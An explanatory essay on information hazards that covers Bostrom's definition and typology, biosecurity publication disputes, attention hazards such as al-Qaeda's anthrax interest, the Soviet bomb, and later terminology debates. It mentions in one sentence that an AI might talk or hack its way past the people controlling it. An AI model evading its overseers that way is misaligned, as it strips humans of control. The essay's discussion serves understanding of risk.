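# Information hazards: what they are, and whether ideas or media can weaken a society

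## What is an information hazard?

An information hazard is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in a 2009 draft and a 2011 paper. Biosecurity researchers have since adopted it because published results in their field can help someone do damage. The concept is broad enough to include both the genome of a deadly virus and a spoiler for a novel.

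In October 2005 the journal *Nature* published the sequence of the influenza strain behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which killed more than 50 million people. According to American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012), scientists had pieced the virus together from old army pathology samples and the body of an Inupiat woman that had lain in ice for more than 75 years. A board of biosecurity experts had reviewed the work beforehand and concluded that the benefits of publication far exceeded the risks. In *A recipe for destruction* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy disagreed, calling the release of the genome "extremely foolish". They considered the genome a weapon design, and thought publishing it was worse than publishing the plans for an atomic bomb, because a bomb-maker would still have to find plutonium or enriched uranium.

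A reader who learns the murderer's name in chapter two of a novel loses the suspense of the remaining chapters. Bostrom (2011) gives a similar example from his own family in *Information Hazards*. When work made his father miss a big football match, he would avoid the news until he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could never resist hinting at the result.

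Both cases fit Bostrom's definition, which covers sharing true information that may lead to harm, however small. The genome might help a third party to kill, while the ending directly causes a small harm to the person who hears it.

### Where the idea comes from

People told stories about dangerous knowledge long before anyone tried to define it. The draft of *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) opens with an epigraph from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow". The published paper lacks the epigraph, but both versions have a footnote on forbidden knowledge as a theme of literature and myth. The footnote cites Roger Shattuck's 1996 book on the subject, which begins with Prometheus.

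The modern form of the worry is about technology. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics require much less of an attacker than twentieth-century weapons did. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large undertakings. With the new technologies, a small group would need only the knowledge, a danger Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought nobody could take an idea back once it was out, so he proposed what he called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. These took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy, so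 by developing them the United States would have been creating new threats to itself.

Joy's proposal met with hostility. A co-founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that Joy had joined a "centuries-old procession" of theocrats, autocrats and technocrats who attack the pursuit of knowledge.

Bostrom does not take a side in this dispute. In a footnote, he cites Joy as a well-known advocate of one possible response to dangerous knowledge, mentions the opposite response of loyalty to free inquiry, and says it is hard to tell which is better. He aims to catalogue the harms information can cause, and leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with its benefits. He starts by observing that almost everyone favours truth, at least officially. Even a creationist who wants evolution out of the schools believes he is removing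 an error. Yet people readily accept many exceptions. Courts shield jurors from some information, journals hide reviewers' names, and drug trials depend on patients not knowing who got the placebo. Bostrom's term covers both the harms these practices guard against and the ones Joy fears.

### The definition, clause by clause

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information that "may cause harm ...". The 2009 draft already contained the full wording.

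An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if nobody is ever harmed. In a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, Michael Aird gives the example of a paper on a technology that looks dangerous. Writing the paper can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The 1918 flu genome may be a similar case. By 2012, an article in American Scientist held that the strain would in all likelihood no longer cause a worldwide pandemic, because people had some immunity from related strains, nearly 450 million doses of flu vaccine were given each year, and doctors had antibiotics against the secondary infections that were a leading cause of death in 1918. If that is right, Kurzweil and Joy overrated the danger, but the genome could still have been an information hazard.

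*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which brought Bostrom's definition into the study of biological risk, describes a harder case. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The journal agreed to their request to publish without depositing the genetic sequence. Other laboratories later tested strains of the organism and contradicted the report, both on how novel the sequence was and on whether the antitoxins worked. The sequence was plainly an information hazard on the evidence of 2013, but much less of one on the later evidence. Bostrom does not say whether "risk" means risk given what people know at the time or risk given the facts. Aird's example only makes sense on the first reading, which is also the only one a scientist can use when deciding whether to publish. That reading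 has a drawback, though, because withholding the sequence, as Lewis and colleagues point out, severely restricted the number of groups able to work on countermeasures at a time when people thought none existed.

Aird calls information a hazard only when there is some specific reason to expect harm. When someone has no such reason but thinks a possible risk is worth bearing in mind, Aird would call the information a "potential information hazard". Otherwise, the label could apply to all of biology and would no longer distinguish hazardous information from any other kind.

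*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) tries to draw this kind of line in practice. It proposes sorting biological data into five tiers according to how much each kind is likely to help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, such as predicting more transmissible variants of a pandemic virus. The bottom tier holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues offer early evidence for the higher tiers. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes out of its training data, and it did poorly on tasks about human viruses. When some of the same researchers trained it further on human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. That is a specific reason in Aird's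 sense, at least for viral sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the assignment of other data to tiers is still a set of hypotheses.

Bostrom's own definition uses "potential" differently, to describe the spread of information. A blueprint in a safe is therefore an information hazard if it might leak. Bostrom applies this to military research, where a country that invents a new weapon produces information that its enemy may later get through spies or observation. The country may then end up fighting against its own inventions. Lewis and colleagues quote the definition without the words about potential dissemination, but their toxin example fits only if those words are included, because the researchers never released the sequence.

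### Why only true information

Bostrom leaves out harm from falsehoods because many of the ways it happens are obvious. For example, people can come to harm by believing that a carcinogenic drug is safe, or that a safe drug is carcinogenic. Harm from true information is easier to overlook, and Bostrom wanted to draw attention to it. This restriction limits his subject and doesn't mean that either kind of information does more damage than the other. Some later writers have dropped the restriction.

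The information can be true even when it is about something untrue. The murder in a detective novel never happened, but it is true that the novel ends with the butler's arrest. Bostrom gives the example of a man who does whatever a certain scripture tells him and has not yet come across the verse that commands him to drink sea water. The command is bad advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this could hurt him.

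The vocabulary for falsehoods comes largely from *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm, as when someone forwards a mistaken health tip to relatives. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone knowingly spreads to deceive. The report also defines malinformation, which is true information that someone spreads to cause harm, such as a private person's home address published so that strangers will harass them.

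Of these, only malinformation overlaps with Bostrom's concept. Information counts as malinformation only if the person spreading it means to cause harm, but it is an information hazard if it might lead to harm, whatever anyone intended. The scientists who published the 1918 genome wanted to help the world prepare for the next pandemic, so their paper was not malinformation, but it could still be an information hazard.

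Bostrom also excludes commands. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" gives out information that can obviously do a great deal of harm, but Bostrom calls this a trivial case. He refers to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied how people do things by speaking, such as promising or giving orders. The dictator's words start a war because soldiers obey the order, and what they learn about the world has little to do with it. Bostrom gives no further argument, but if commands counted, so would every order to a firing squad, and the concept would no longer be tied to knowledge. By contrast, a spy who hears of the invasion plan and tells the other side passes on a fact, which is an information hazard for the invading army.

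### Whose harm, and how much

The last clause covers two kinds of harm. Information may harm someone directly, as when a letter tells a dying mother that her son has fallen in a distant war. Or it may enable someone to do harm, as when a burglar finds out where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. In the burglar's case, the danger depends partly on the information and partly on who has it, a point Lewis and colleagues emphasize. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. The same biological finding might be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a lone terrorist who lacks the equipment and practical skill to use it.

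Whether something counts as a hazard can also depend on whose side one takes. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal in hiding. If the police learn where he is, they can arrest him, which harms him. Bostrom says that if this harm is right, one should not classify the possibility of it as a risk. From the criminal's point of view, there is still an information hazard, because someone may report his whereabouts. Calling a possible outcome a risk therefore implies judging that it would be bad.

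This makes the concept very broad. Bostrom even includes a job applicant losing out to a rival who knew more. By that standard, almost any useful fact is a hazard to someone, so readers learn little from the label unless they also know who stands to lose and how much.

Information can be a hazard and still do more good than harm. Bostrom says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be so much larger. He even counts medical and agricultural advances that save infants' lives as hazards, because they could contribute to overpopulation, but he adds that this risk does not make an advance bad on balance. The dispute over the 1918 genome was about whether the benefits of publishing it outweighed the risks. Neither the biosecurity board nor its critics denied that there was some risk. Kurzweil and Joy, who disagreed with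 the board, granted that the research had scientific value. They suggested publishing particular insights from it and sharing the full sequence only with scientists who had suitable security assurances.

This definition covers a plague genome, a football score and a fugitive's address, which raises the question of what kinds of hazard there are and whether Bostrom has drawn the limits in the right place. A second question is whether ideas, or the media that carry them, can leave a whole society less able to reason. In most of the cases so far, one can identify the harmful fact and the people it might hurt. But Bostrom also writes that information can damage "cultures, norms, and markets" without making any enemy stronger, and he wonders in passing whether television has had an effect on people in general comparable to that of widespread opiate use. He offers no evidence for the comparison.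 Others have since made larger claims of this sort about social media and language models, often covering false information as well as true.

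## Which kinds of information hazard did Bostrom distinguish?

Bostrom classifies each information hazard in two ways, by transfer mode and by effect. Transfer mode is the form the information takes, such as detailed data or a general idea. The effects range from strengthening an enemy to spoiling a film. The 1918 flu genome, for example, is a data hazard by mode, because the danger lies in the exact sequence, and by effect it is one of the hazards that come with progress in biology.

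### The six transfer modes

| Mode | What creates the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a pathogen's genome or the blueprint of a bomb |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without the details |
| Attention hazard | Drawing notice to ideas or data that are already public |
| Template hazard | An example that others copy, such as a firm's way of working or a person's conduct |
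| Signaling hazard | What a statement or an act reveals about the person behind it |
| Evocation hazard | A manner of presentation that sets off harmful states of mind |

How much detail is dangerous depends on who receives it. A trained physicist with a laboratory may need only the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, because he can work out the rest. Someone without the training would need a blueprint and might still be unable to use it. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can provide valuable information, because it makes others more likely to try it and succeed.

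Attention hazards are less obvious, because the information is already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for the effective ones, and anyone who points them out shortens the search. A government that talks mainly about defending against viruses suggests to its enemies that viruses are worth considering as weapons. The better its experts are at finding the country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

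Al-Qaeda's leaders left written evidence of an attention hazard. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri sent a message about biological weapons to the head of the group's military committee, and a journalist later found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that this impression may have come from William Cohen, the American defense secretary, who in 1997 held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995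 attack on the Tokyo subway.

Al-Zawahiri was writing privately about his own reasons, so his message is good evidence that the public warnings played some part. His programme made little progress. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist he recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain. Lewis and colleagues give an earlier example with a worse outcome. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War.

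The remaining modes have less to do with facts or ideas. A template hazard arises when an example can be copied, as when a firm adopts a rival's way of organizing work without learning any particular secret. Signaling hazards arise because people judge speakers by their choice of subject. If a topic attracts crackpots, able researchers may avoid it to protect their reputations, and society loses the research. Evocation hazards come from how something is told. A vivid account of an event can provoke a reaction in the reader that a dry account would not.

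### The grouping by effect

| Group | Type | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness hazard | A competitor learns something and weakens our position |
| | Enemy hazard | An enemy learns something and becomes a greater threat |
| | Intellectual property hazard | A rival firm obtains a firm's intellectual property |
| | Commitment hazard | Knowing something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action |
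| | Knowing-too-much hazard | Knowing something makes a person a target or an object of dislike |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Norm hazard | Information upsets the shared expectations behind a useful norm |
| | Information asymmetry hazard | One party to a deal can learn more than the others, and the market fails |
| | Unveiling hazard | People learn how they themselves stand, which undermines a market or policy that relied on their not knowing |
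| | Recognition hazard | Open acknowledgment ruins a social pretense |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological hazard | An idea combines with people's other beliefs and leads them in a bad direction |
| | Distraction and temptation hazards | Information pulls people away from what they want to think about or do |
| | Role model hazard | Bad examples corrupt the people exposed to them |
| | Biasing hazard | Information triggers or strengthens a bias |
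| | De-biasing hazard | Information weakens a bias that was useful |
| | Neuropsychological hazard | Information does harm because of the particular way human brains work |
| | Information-burying hazard | Irrelevant information makes relevant information harder to find |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction hazard | Information causes sadness or other distress |
| | Disappointment hazard | Bad news makes someone unhappy |
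| | Spoiler hazard | Early disclosure destroys fun that depends on suspense |
| | Mindset hazard | Information changes a person's basic attitude for the worse |
| | Belief-constituted value hazard | Knowing something is bad for a person in itself, however it feels |
| | Embarrassment hazard ("mixed") | Embarrassing facts come out and cause distress or damage a reputation |
| Risks from information technology systems | Information system hazard | Inputs or interactions make a computer system behave badly |
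| | Information infrastructure failure hazard | A system malfunctions, by accident or under attack |
| | Information infrastructure misuse hazard | A system works as designed and serves a harmful purpose |
| | Artificial intelligence hazard | The threat comes from a program's own cognitive abilities |
| Risks from development | Development hazard | Progress in a field creates capabilities that can do harm, whoever the current rivals are |

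#### Enemies

Bostrom concludes from enemy hazards that a country far ahead of its rivals may be safer if it slows its own weapons research. Suppose that weapons come in generations, and that a country cannot keep more than about one generation secret. If it invents new generations faster, its rivals will follow faster too, so its lead will be no longer and both sides will sooner have weapons that make war more destructive. There may also be a limit to how much weapons can improve. If the hydrogen bomb is close to the most that a deterrent weapon can do, everyone will eventually have one and the leader will lose its advantage. The leader then has a reason to move as slowly as it can while staying safely ahead.

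The argument depends on how secrets leak, and Bostrom offers only a "perhaps" on this point. He also gives the opposing argument that a leader that keeps making discoveries might stay a few steps ahead even though each one eventually leaks.

#### Norms and pretenses

A norm hazard arises when information could move a society from a good state to a worse one by changing what people expect of each other, even if no enemy is involved. People drive on the right because they expect other drivers to, and the left would work just as well if everyone chose it. With corruption, one outcome is much better than the other. Bostrom argues that people in a society with little corruption may do best by being honest and trusting, while in a very corrupt society the same behavior lets others take advantage of them. If a newspaper accurately reports that half of a city's officials take bribes, some honest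 officials may conclude that only fools refuse and start taking bribes too. The report could instead lead to prosecutions that reduce corruption, and the concept of a norm hazard doesn't help predict which will happen.

Bostrom also treats money as a kind of norm, since it works only while people expect others to accept it, and he gives counterfeiting as an example of a norm hazard. The example fits poorly in a catalogue of harms from true information, because a forged banknote works by deceiving people. His other examples fit better, including information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and stop using what they privately know.

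A recognition hazard arises when people already know a fact but openly acknowledging it would do harm. Bostrom's example is of two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both know what happened, and each may know that the other knows. But if the second man pretends not to notice, and the first later remarks that the room is rather warm, someone can open a window without embarrassing anyone. If either man mentioned what had happened, neither would learn anything new, but they could no longer avoid the embarrassment.

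The same situation could exist across a whole country, for instance if most people privately disbelieved the official election results but no one said so in public. Many would welcome someone saying it. As with the fugitive hiding from the police, calling the disclosure a hazard assumes that the pretense was worth keeping.

#### Beliefs and biases

Almost any dangerous idea is dangerous only in combination with other beliefs. The idea of a nuclear bomb is harmless if the person who has it knows no physics. Bostrom therefore distinguishes cases where the other beliefs are true, as with the physics, from cases where they are false or incomplete, and reserves the term "ideological hazard" for the second kind. If a man's scripture tells him to drink sea water, for example, the verse harms him only because he falsely believes he ought to do whatever the book says.

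Bostrom considers twentieth-century history ample evidence that bad ideologies can be extremely dangerous. He finds the danger difficult to reduce because ideology can also do good, as in the American civil rights movement. Radical ideas may be especially risky, but in a society with slavery, complete abolition is both radical and right. He knows of no simple, generally acceptable method for telling good ideologies from bad. The term "ideological hazard" is therefore hard to apply to a current controversy, where the two sides disagree about which beliefs are false.

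Biasing hazards have some experimental support. Bostrom cites a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin before estimating what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Those who saw a higher number tended to give higher estimates, so a true but irrelevant piece of information made their judgment worse. Knowledge about biases can also backfire, by giving a clever person more ways to dismiss objections and explain away inconvenient facts.

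A de-biasing hazard is the risk of harm from information that corrects a useful bias. If entrepreneurs, inventors and young academics saw their chances of success accurately, fewer of them might try, and society might lose the benefits of the few who succeed. Since there are also biasing hazards, true information can count as a hazard whether it makes people more biased or less. Judging a real case requires knowing how much harm and how much good the bias does, and to whom.

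Role model hazards work through imitation, which can happen even when people know the model is bad and would rather not be influenced. Bostrom mentions parents who keep their children away from delinquent friends. His strongest example is the "Werther effect", named after a wave of suicides among young men that followed Goethe's 1774 novel. He reports that several later studies found a link between media coverage of well-known suicides and further suicides. This is one of his few examples of harm to many people at once for which he cites several studies.

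An information-burying hazard arises when other information makes something harder to find, even if nobody believes anything false. For example, when a court orders a company to hand over incriminating documents, its lawyers may include so many other genuine records that the prosecution cannot find the incriminating ones before the trial. The harm comes from the time needed to search, which would also hinder a perfectly unbiased reader with limited time, so it is odd that Bostrom classifies this hazard under irrationality and error.

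#### States of mind and private harms

A mindset hazard is a change in someone's whole outlook. Bostrom takes his main example from Nietzsche, who warned that too much history, approached in the wrong way, could sap people's zest for life and keep a culture from producing anything new. Any harm would come from the accumulation of historical knowledge, so withholding one dangerous item could not prevent it. Bostrom writes that this is a mindset hazard if Nietzsche is right.

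Most of the other types in this group mainly affect individuals. The football score that Bostrom's grandfather gave away is a spoiler hazard, and the letter to the dying mother is a disappointment hazard. Embarrassment usually affects one person or firm, but Bostrom also finds it in national politics, and he attributes the Apollo programme to American embarrassment over Sputnik. He also cites a study of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which found evidence that members of its policy committee voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts of their meetings would be published.

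#### Computer systems and technical progress

Among information technology hazards, Bostrom separates systems that break from systems that work as intended but do harm. A government database of citizens' private information may be perfectly secure and still dangerous, because a later government could use it against people it considers disloyal. He asks how useful a modern Stalin would find old emails and search queries, written before the dictator came to power by people who had no reason to be careful. Artificial intelligence hazards differ because the threat comes from the program's cognitive abilities, which might let it talk or hack its way past the people who are supposed to control it.

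Development hazards come from the growth of knowledge in general. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, physicists who had entered the field for the joy of discovery found they had played a part in the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people. Bostrom extends the point to the earlier basic research in quantum and particle physics that made the bomb possible. He thinks those physicists may have had an excuse for not foreseeing the consequences, but that scientists who know this history have much less excuse. He expects similar dangers from other fields, including some that affect how a society governs itself. Better surveillance and lie detection, together with a social science that could predict unrest, might in the worst case help create a permanent totalitarian state.

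### One case through both schemes

Suppose a government publishes proof that a new weapon is possible, without any details of how to build it. Bostrom would classify this by mode as an idea hazard. By effect, he would call it an enemy hazard if the danger is that a particular rival will become stronger, or a development hazard if the weapon would be likely to cause a severe accident or if a wide range of states, groups and individuals could abuse it. He accepts that one technology can pose both hazards, and that the line between them is somewhat vague.

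The Soviet atomic bomb is a real case of this kind, though it involved several modes. An article in the *New York Times* in 1940 first alerted Soviet researchers to the progress of nuclear work in the United States and Germany, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of a book by the historian David Holloway. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Bostrom warns that attempts at concealment can provide clues of this sort. This one may have had little effect on the Soviet leadership, though, because it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to National Museum of Nuclear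 Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Spies gave the Soviet Union data, including a sketch of the American bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but the Soviet leaders felt no urgency. According to one KGB officer, the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected the reports were disinformation meant to lure the country into spending a fortune on something that would never work. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin told the head of the Soviet programme to ask for whatever he liked.

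Carnegie Quarterly's account only partly supports the conclusion that the demonstration mattered more than the stolen data. The bombings proved that the weapon worked, but they also showed that the United States had it and would use it, and Holloway thinks Stalin feared the American monopoly. Soviet physicists already knew the idea and had made good progress between 1939 and 1941 on the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, but the bombings changed the minds of the politicians who controlled the money. The stolen data still saved time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the best estimates are that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American design.

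This was an enemy hazard for the United States, since a rival got the bomb sooner. It was also a development hazard for everyone else, because a nuclear war could have killed people in countries outside the conflict. Bostrom puts the possible toll of an all-out exchange between NATO and the Soviet Union at more than a billion civilians.

### How well the classification works

Bostrom acknowledges that the types overlap. He labels embarrassment "mixed" because it commonly combines psychological reaction, belief-constituted value and competitiveness hazards. Commitment hazards are sometimes enemy or competitiveness hazards, but they can also affect a person who has no opponent. A bad role model is a role model hazard by effect and a template hazard by mode, so the second label adds little here.

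His table also differs from his text. In the text he defines robot hazards, which come from a machine's physical capabilities, but he leaves them out of the table. He lists artificial intelligence hazards in the table as a kind of information system hazard, but writes in the text that they usually are not. Online copies have spread the table's version. The forum LessWrong reproduces the table, and *Types of information hazards*, a list of the definitions posted on another forum, also puts artificial intelligence under information systems. That list also drops the word "mixed" when it places embarrassment under belief-constituted value.

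The groups overlap partly because they classify hazards by different features. "Adversarial" refers to the relationship between two parties, "irrationality and error" to how the harm comes about, "valuable states and activities" to what gets damaged, and "information technology" to the kind of system involved. If a hostile state learns of a flaw in the software that runs a bank, the case is both an enemy hazard and an information infrastructure failure hazard.

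This matters little for Bostrom's purpose, which was to name overlooked risks. A journal editor who thinks only of blueprints can go down the list and notice that an article may be dangerous because of the attention it draws, even if every fact in it is already public. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a taxonomy of AI hazards in much the same way. The taxonomy helps assessors think of specific dangers, but the listed hazards are only illustrative, so assessors have to add their own.

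This list can't be used to count harms, because one event may appear under several headings and a heading may cover no important events. Bostrom does not estimate or weigh the harms. He explains in a footnote that he aims to clarify the concepts, not to describe any particular phenomenon in detail. His examples therefore show only that a kind of harm is possible. The wheel of fortune shows that an irrelevant number can distort a guess, but not that such distortions have a significant combined effect on a country. In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird judges the concept of information hazards most useful for large-scale and technological risks, which make up only a small part of the table.

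Bostrom's labels don't show how severe a hazard is, as a comparison by Lewis and colleagues illustrates. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some people feared that the same change could produce a smallpox virus that escaped the vaccine. Bostrom's scheme would give this result and the botulinum toxin of 2013 much the same labels, since each is a technical finding that an enemy or a terrorist might use. But Lewis and colleagues consider the worst case for mousepox to be a catastrophe that threatens civilization, and the worst case for the toxin to be a new weapon of terror, because even states had struggled to spread such toxins widely.

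They reach this judgment by asking who could misuse the information, how much it adds to what is already widely available, and how much it would help people working on a defense. Knowing a hazard's type isn't enough to answer these questions. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, they regard the piece hardest to discover as the most dangerous to publish. All this is easier to judge for a virus than for a norm hazard or a mindset hazard, which may have no misuser whose skills one could assess, and whose harm, if it exists, is spread thinly over many people and years.

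## Must the information be true, and whom must it harm?

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but it counts harm to anyone. Later writers have objected to both choices. Some want a separate word for information that harms the person who learns it. Others worry about falsehoods, or about media that carry both true and false material.

### Harm to the knower and harm to everyone

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed narrowing the word "infohazard", the usual short form of Bostrom's term. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. Yudkowsky thought this collectively destructive information needed its own name, and suggested "sociohazard"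 and later "exfohazard". He wanted to keep "infohazard" for the rarer case of information that people would themselves ask not to be told. His standard example was a spoiler, which someone halfway through a book might pay a penny not to hear.

Yudkowsky gave the word's connotations as his reason. In fiction, an infohazard is often a picture or idea that harms whoever encounters it, like the image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" that kills anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky worried that people were using the same slightly mystical word for a weapon recipe, which is dangerous in a much more ordinary way.

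The blogger eukaryote had already noticed the confusion and proposed the opposite remedy. Biosecurity researchers were using the word in its broad sense, so eukaryote suggested leaving it to them and calling information that harms the person who knows it a "cognitohazard". One example was the knowledge that an online shop will deliver a five-pound bag of sweets whenever you like, which is a hazard only to people who love the sweets.

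The two proposals differ in substance as well as in name. Yudkowsky's covers information that people would rather not hear, while eukaryote's covers information that harms the people who hear it. A spoiler fits both definitions. The news about the sweets may fit only eukaryote's, because someone with a weakness for them could be delighted to hear it. Anything that is pleasant to learn but bad for the learner will fit only eukaryote's definition.

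Neither proposal has settled the matter. Some people who replied to Yudkowsky wanted to reserve "infohazard" for collectively destructive information, which they thought was more important and more often what people meant by the word. The AI company Conjecture uses the word this way in its internal policy, giving the example of information that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's).

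"Exfohazard" is also used more loosely. Liu and Writer's script for an educational video, *Can knowledge hurt you*, describes exfohazards as knowledge that is dangerous to a society, but its examples include corporate trade secrets. A leaked trade secret hurts one firm and may help its customers. The script's fentanyl example is closer to what Yudkowsky meant. In the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler way to make the drug, and illegal laboratories used it to produce much more, which contributed to the later rise in overdose deaths. Each laboratory could profit from the recipe, but the public would have been better off if none of them had it.

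### Hazards as conflicts of interest

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made a more basic objection in 2021. She argued that the idea of an information hazard mostly describes situations in which people want different things. In a two-player strategy game, for example, a player who finds out what the opponent is building gains as much as the opponent loses. Taylor thought it strange to call this a hazard, since the opponent had been benefiting from the other player's ignorance.

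To support this, she labeled 33 of Bostrom's types according to the examples he gives. She found 12 plainly adversarial, including enemy hazards and knowing-too-much hazards. Another nine were partly or ambiguously adversarial, or involved people whose interests diverged in some other way. Nearly all of the remaining 12 depended on people not being ideally rational, as with biases and spoilers. Taylor also offered a proof that an ideally rational individual can never expect to lose by learning something, so she expected harm without conflict to be unusual.

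Taylor looked for a case in which people with the same goal are worse off for knowing more. Two friends who can't contact each other want to meet, and both know of only one café, so they both go there. If a billboard tells them about a second café, they may end up in different places. Taylor was not satisfied with this example, because it works only if the two cafés are about equally good. If one is clearly better, both friends will go there.

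The count is weaker evidence than the café example. Taylor acknowledged that Bostrom's examples might be a biased sample, and several of her labels depend on which example she looked at. She labels template hazards adversarial because Bostrom mentions firms copying their competitors, but he also mentions people who pick up a bad role model's habits without noticing. She labels signaling hazards adversarial too, although researchers who create one by avoiding a disreputable topic aren't anyone's adversaries. Her list leaves out development hazards, which don't depend on an existing rivalry and include some of the gravest dangers in Bostrom's paper.

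When someone withholds information for another person's own good, Taylor recommends asking who would lose if it came out. She describes a large technology company that did not let its engineers read the GDPR, the European privacy law, and had lawyers give them guidelines instead. The guidelines were easier to follow, but this also let the company say that it was not knowingly breaking the law. Taylor adds that people who keep such information from others have usually chosen to learn it themselves, and that she has rarely, if ever, heard one of them regret it.

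Yudkowsky replied that "secret" is already the word for information that one person wants to keep from another because it would help the second and hurt the first. He wanted to reserve the technical term for two less common cases, in which a true fact harms the person who knows it, or a group's shared knowledge harms the group. Taylor answered that Bostrom's definition includes secrets, and that Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had often used "infohazard" for dangerous technological secrets.

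Yudkowsky's distinction is consistent with much of what Taylor says about Bostrom's list, and still allows for the case that matters most to the question about society, in which information makes the group itself worse off. But that case can be hard to tell from a secret. Suppose a mayor asks a newspaper not to report how many officials take bribes, because the news would encourage more corruption. The mayor may be right about the norm hazard and also be taking bribes.

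### Does it have to be true?

The word "true" in Bostrom's definition is redundant if, as Luciano Floridi proposes, false statements are not information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* discusses this proposal, known as the veridicality thesis. Scarantino and Piccinini reject it in *Information Without Truth*, arguing that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow someone to have the information that something is so even when it isn't. Bostrom himself writes of "false information", so in his usage the word "true" does exclude something.

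A few years before Bostrom's draft, Müller (2006) had divided the subject differently in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, considering three kinds of information that people might want to stop from spreading: known falsehoods, "corrupting" information and "dangerous" information. Corrupting information supposedly makes a person's character worse, as people often say of pornography and scenes of cruelty. Müller finds it debatable whether this happens, and points out that past moralists gave similar warnings about texts that might weaken religious faith.

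Müller defines dangerous information as information that it would be wrong for anyone to use. His clearest example is a way to kill all life on Earth at once. Few real cases are so clear, because even a recipe for poison could have been used to kill Hitler. He therefore adopts a weaker test, which counts information as dangerous if its good uses are so rare that only a few specialists should have it.

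Bostrom's restriction to true information makes sense for information that gives people new abilities. A bomb recipe has to work before anyone can use it, so dangerous information of this kind is nearly always true in the relevant sense. The restriction makes less sense for material that affects people's character or habits of thought. If scenes of torture coarsen the people who watch them, a staged scene might do so as much as a real one.

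An idea can also start out true and become false as people repeat it. Convergence Analysis has proposed the term "memetic downside risk" for the risk of unintended harm from the way ideas change as they spread. People copy ideas imperfectly, and according to Convergence Analysis, the versions that survive will tend to be simpler, more striking or more useful, or only seem more useful. For instance, a scientist may report that a treatment shows promise against cancer but warn that the sample was unrepresentative and the test only exploratory. A version that leaves out the warnings and says the treatment cures cancer will seem more useful to readers, so more of them may pass it on.

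Something like this happened to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. It had popularized "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. It thought only a minority of people should do this, but that qualification got lost, and it became known mainly for advising people to earn money. By its own account, this put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its work.

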